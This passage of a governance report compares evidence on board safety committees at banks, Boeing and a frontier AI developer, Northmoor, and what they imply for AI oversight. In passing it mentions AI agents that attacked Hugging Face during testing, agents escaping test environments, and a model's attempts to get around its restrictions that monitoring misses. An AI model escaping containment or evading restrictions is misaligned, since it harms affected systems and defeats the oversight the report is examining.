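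A federal law that overrode state rules on AI would most clearly threaten state laws written for AI developers, such as a safety committee requirement. Charity supervision and ordinary contracts would probably survive. Consumer and nuisance claims fall in between, because OpenAI could argue that a lawsuit over how it tests models amounts to AI regulation. Drafters who want states to keep these powers should say so in the federal bill.

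A company can also reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. If Northmoor's founder wanted to do the same, his 60% would normally satisfy the shareholder vote, and he, the finance chief and the two fund partners would make up a majority of the board's six remaining directors. A charter that protects the committee should therefore require the same two-thirds vote, or the same outside consent, for a merger or a move to another state. Otherwise the founder could use either one to replace the charter and remove the protection.

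Moving a headquarters is harder than changing a state of incorporation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions California won. A developer that left would still be subject to California's rules on the models it sold there. But a committee rule that applied only to sales would miss the kind of testing that led to California's lawsuit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale.

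## Do independent committees change what companies do?

A board safety committee can meet every rule on independence, size and vacancies and still leave managers' decisions unchanged. Researchers have looked for the effects of independent committees mainly in company accounts and bank losses. They have found some benefit from an independent majority and from relevant expertise, but much less from requiring every member to be independent. Very little of this research concerns dangerous products.

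### Audit committees and honest accounts

The best-known test of audit committees is *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2000), by April Klein, an accounting researcher at New York University. Klein examined 687 sets of annual accounts from S&P 500 companies in the early 1990s. For each set, she estimated the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that the company's sales and equipment could not explain. A large unexplained gap in either direction suggests that managers adjusted profits.

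These gaps were about a third smaller at companies where most of the audit committee was independent, after allowing for differences such as company size and debt. But companies whose committees were entirely independent did no better than the rest. On this evidence, Northmoor would lose little by adding a fund partner to its two independent members.

The 50% threshold may be partly due to chance. In a simpler version of the test, Klein also tried thresholds of 40% and 60%, and neither gave a significant result. The published version, *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), adds a check on companies that made their boards or audit committees less independent, and finds that their unexplained gaps grew considerably.

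Klein also found smaller gaps where an outside investor with at least 5% of the shares sat on the audit committee, though only about a dozen of the 687 cases had such an investor on the committee. This finding is no reason to feel reassured about Northmoor's fund partners, because an investor who wants accurate accounts may not want the company to be cautious about releases.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reviewed 16 studies of fully independent audit committees. Ten found no improvement in either the company's performance or the honesty of its accounts, one had inconsistent results, and five found an improvement. Romano, a Yale law professor who wanted Congress to make the independence rule optional, considered three of those five unreliable. A few studies found that financial expertise mattered more than full independence. Her review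 gives reason not to expect much from replacing a committee's last non-independent member, but it does not show that a committee of managers would do as well as an independent one.

Most of these studies compare companies that chose different committees, and better-run companies may have chosen more independent ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the listing standards that followed it allowed a better test, because they forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied. If independence matters, the companies that had to change should have improved relative to the others.

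In 2009 Chhaochharia and Grinstein used this method and found that chief executives' pay fell about 17% more at companies that had to make their boards more independent. Three years later Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan reworked the analysis and traced almost three-quarters of that difference to two of the 865 companies. They also found that requiring an independent pay committee raised chief executives' pay.

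In a 2010 study of the mandate, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas reported that the effect of adding outside directors depended on how easily an outsider could learn about the company. Companies performed better after adding outsiders when information was easy to get, and worse when it was hard to get. Frontier AI developers are especially hard for outsiders to understand, because the most important facts about them may be in unpublished test results. The study measured performance for shareholders, not safety, but it suggests that a rule on independence will work poorly without a rule on access to information.

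Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017) summarises a University of Michigan paper that also criticises the Act's independence rules, arguing that American rules rely too much on independent directors and too little on shareholders to control managers. Relying more on shareholders suits the oversight of company accounts better than the oversight of AI safety.

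### Banks and large losses

A bank's risk committee is supposed to prevent rare, very large losses, which is closer to a safety committee's job than reviewing financial accounts is. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large American banking groups between 1994 and 2009. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days.

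Four of the score's six components describe the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank. One is whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives. The remaining two components are whether the board's risk committee has an independent member with experience in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average. The score does not measure the proportion of independent members, so the study is better evidence for a powerful risk officer than for an independent committee. Ellul and Yerramilli also acknowledge that a bank that becomes more cautious may both cut its risks and strengthen its controls, although their further tests suggest that this does not explain the whole result.

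Few AI developers describe a similar risk officer in their safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of the review of twelve companies' policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that only Anthropic's policy documented such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A company may have a risk officer whom its policy does not mention, but a board committee without one would itself have to find the people who know about problems.

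The Dodd-Frank Act's risk committee requirement allowed a stronger test. It initially covered listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), researchers describe their study of the law's effects. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

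The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using measures of risk such as bad loans and swings in share prices. The new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. This is the best evidence available on compulsory risk committees, and it does not support the idea that forcing a reluctant company to create one makes the company safer.

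Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that a good committee need not reduce a bank's risk, because its job is to make sure the board knows what risks the bank is taking, and a better-informed bank may reasonably take more of them. They too found no fall in risk at banks that created a committee because of the Act. But among banks that had created one before 2010, those with more expertise on the committee had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. These banks had chosen to have a committee and who sat on it, so those with more expert committees may have been better managed anyway.

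A safety committee that trusts its developer's safeguards might also approve more ambitious models, which could put both shareholders and outsiders at greater risk.

*Risk governance*, a study of American banking groups, is more favourable to boards. It found that performance improved significantly at groups whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Again, this association does not show that the practices caused the improvement, and the practices concern what a board does more than who sits on it.

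Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year. Senate investigators later found that the office responsible had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank's system could detect the problem, but nobody with enough authority used it to stop the trades in time.

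### Safety and environmental committees

There is much less research on board committees for safety or the environment. In 2013 Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho studied companies in environmentally sensitive industries and concluded that their boards' environmental arrangements, including committees, were mostly symbolic. Only a few were associated with better environmental performance.

Recall counts can mislead as a measure of product safety. In a 2021 study of 4,271 medical product recalls, Wowak and colleagues found that companies with women on the board recalled the most dangerous products about 28 days sooner than other companies did, and also recalled more products with minor defects. A simple count would have made those companies look less safe. The study concerns the whole board, not a committee, but it shows that more careful directors can produce more recalls.

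The evidence for disclosure is stronger. The Dodd-Frank Act also required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records, even though a regulator's website already published them. In 2017, Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with other mines and reported that the requirement had reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. Unlike most faults in AI models, mining injuries are common enough to count and easy for investors to understand. Even so, the study shows that publicity can improve safety in a dangerous industry, and nobody has yet shown that a board committee can.

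### Boeing's safety committee

A company can adopt most of the recommended reforms and still have a serious failure, as Boeing did. In April 2019, a month after the second 737 MAX crash, its board set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. Later that year the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. Boeing also created a central safety organisation, whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer.

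The November 2021 settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit over the crashes required several changes in governance:

- Boeing had to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and keep at least three such directors.
- It had to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate.
- It had to appoint an ombudsperson, for at least five years, to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.
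- It had to report publicly each year on its safety improvements.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Boeing workers had opened the panel during a factory repair without making the required record, so no inspector knew to check it afterwards. The aircraft had left the factory in autumn 2023, four years after Boeing's board created its safety committee.

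The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited production of the 737 MAX, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to the New York Times. A separate group of experts, appointed for a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, reported in February 2024. They had begun work before the panel blew off, so their findings were not just a reaction to that accident. They described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety, and doubted that employees could report problems without fear of retaliation.

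In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations in the months around the accident. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, to approve one that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The ombudsperson's office existed to help certifying employees who came under such pressure.

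The case shows that an expert committee, a formal link to safety staff and a confidential channel for complaints are not enough to guarantee safe products. These measures may still have made a difference. The committee may have prevented other accidents, and Boeing lost many experienced workers in the pandemic, which would have strained any system of oversight. People also study this case because something went wrong, and companies whose safety committees work well are less likely to be studied.

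The details still suggest that a committee needs some way to look for problems outside the area where the last accident happened. Boeing created its committee after a design failure, and the next failure was in manufacturing. The Hugging Face breach likewise fell outside the SSC's best-known power, its authority over releases.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Companies usually choose their own committees, so comparisons between companies can overstate or understate what a committee achieves. A cautious developer may create a strong committee and also build safe models, which makes the committee look more effective than it is. A committee may also look useless or even harmful because the developer created it in response to serious problems.

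Laws that force companies to change avoid some of this, but they rarely change only one thing. The Dodd-Frank Act imposed many requirements besides risk committees. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the study of the Act's effects, found strong evidence that banks' risk fell after the law passed, but no sign that the committees or risk officers had caused the fall. Anyone who simply compared banks before and after the law would have credited the committees. The Accord will raise the same difficulty, because its signatories promised all four of its layers on the same day.

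Disasters that never happen are also much harder to count than accounting errors. Suppose that a developer without a good committee has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a good committee halves this to 1%. Six developers would have about a 30% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe if none had a good committee, and about a 55% chance if they all did. A clean record for the whole industry would therefore be very weak evidence that the committees worked, even if they had halved the risk.

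Researchers could instead study smaller events, which are more frequent. They could count how often agents escape from a test environment, or measure how long a first warning takes to reach the committee. The delay is probably the better measure, because a developer that looks harder for problems will find more escapes but not longer delays.

### How good are the replies to the critics?

Committees depend on managers for information, and the study by Duchin and his co-authors suggests that this can cancel the benefit of independence. The usual proposal is to give the committee its own staff and direct access to outside evaluators. Interviews by Stulz and colleagues with 19 chairs of risk committees, mostly at banks, offer some support for this. All 18 who answered the question said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer. None described a chief executive who had obstructed them. But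 the chairs were describing their own committees, and those with the weakest committees may have been the least willing to talk.

Having safety officers or outside assessors report directly to the committee has also had disappointing results. Boeing's safety chief reported to its committee, and an outside assessor reported to Facebook's privacy committee, yet regulators still alleged serious failings at both companies. No study seems to have examined whether a committee with its own staff makes different decisions. The case for staff rests mostly on the common-sense argument that a director who learns about a problem only from the manager responsible for it will hear that manager's version.

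Directors who are formally independent can still be friends with the chief executive. In 2009 Hwang and Kim looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the hundred largest American companies, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors, but only 62% did when directors with such ties were no longer counted as independent. Boards that were independent in both senses paid chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results.

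Coles, Daniel and Naveen found in 2014 that directors who joined before the chief executive were better monitors than those who joined later, even when both were formally independent. At a company still run by its founder, such as Northmoor, almost every director joined after the chief executive. The finding is reasonable evidence for letting someone other than the founder choose the committee's members. It supports protected tenure only indirectly, because it concerns who appointed a director, not who can remove one. Facebook's privacy committee had both protections, but one committee with a disputed record is not enough to show whether they worked.

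Critics also suspect that many committees exist only for show. The poor results for compulsory bank committees fit this suspicion, though the chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed described active work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average score of 1.7 for how often their committee disagreed with management about risk policy. Managers may have consulted the committee early and taken its advice, or the committee may have seldom pushed back.

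The power to stop a release is the most convincing reply to the concern that a committee may be only a formality, because a well-written charter and regular meetings are not enough to provide it. The evidence is still thin. Kolter testified that the SSC had formally delayed two models, which shows that a committee with this power will sometimes use it, but not whether the delays made the models safer. No statistical study tests a similar power, since audit and risk committees do not normally approve each product before it goes on sale.

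The evidence supports the critics on directors' lack of time. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) studied cases in which a director or chief executive died and the surviving directors had to take on more committee work. Share prices tended to fall at other companies where those directors served, which suggests that investors expected worse oversight there. A vacancy on Northmoor's committee could similarly affect how carefully the remaining members do the rest of their work, as well as how many of them vote. Limiting members' other commitments is therefore one of the better-supported reforms, although the study measured investors' expectations, not directors' decisions.

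Extra rules can also use up the time they are meant to protect. The bank committee chairs estimated that their committees spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for and responding to inspections. If the same were true at Northmoor, each member would spend about 16 of their 32 days a year on regulatory matters. Some of that work would improve safety, but each extra certificate or report would leave members less time to ask why the monitoring still misses some of the model's attempts to get around its restrictions.
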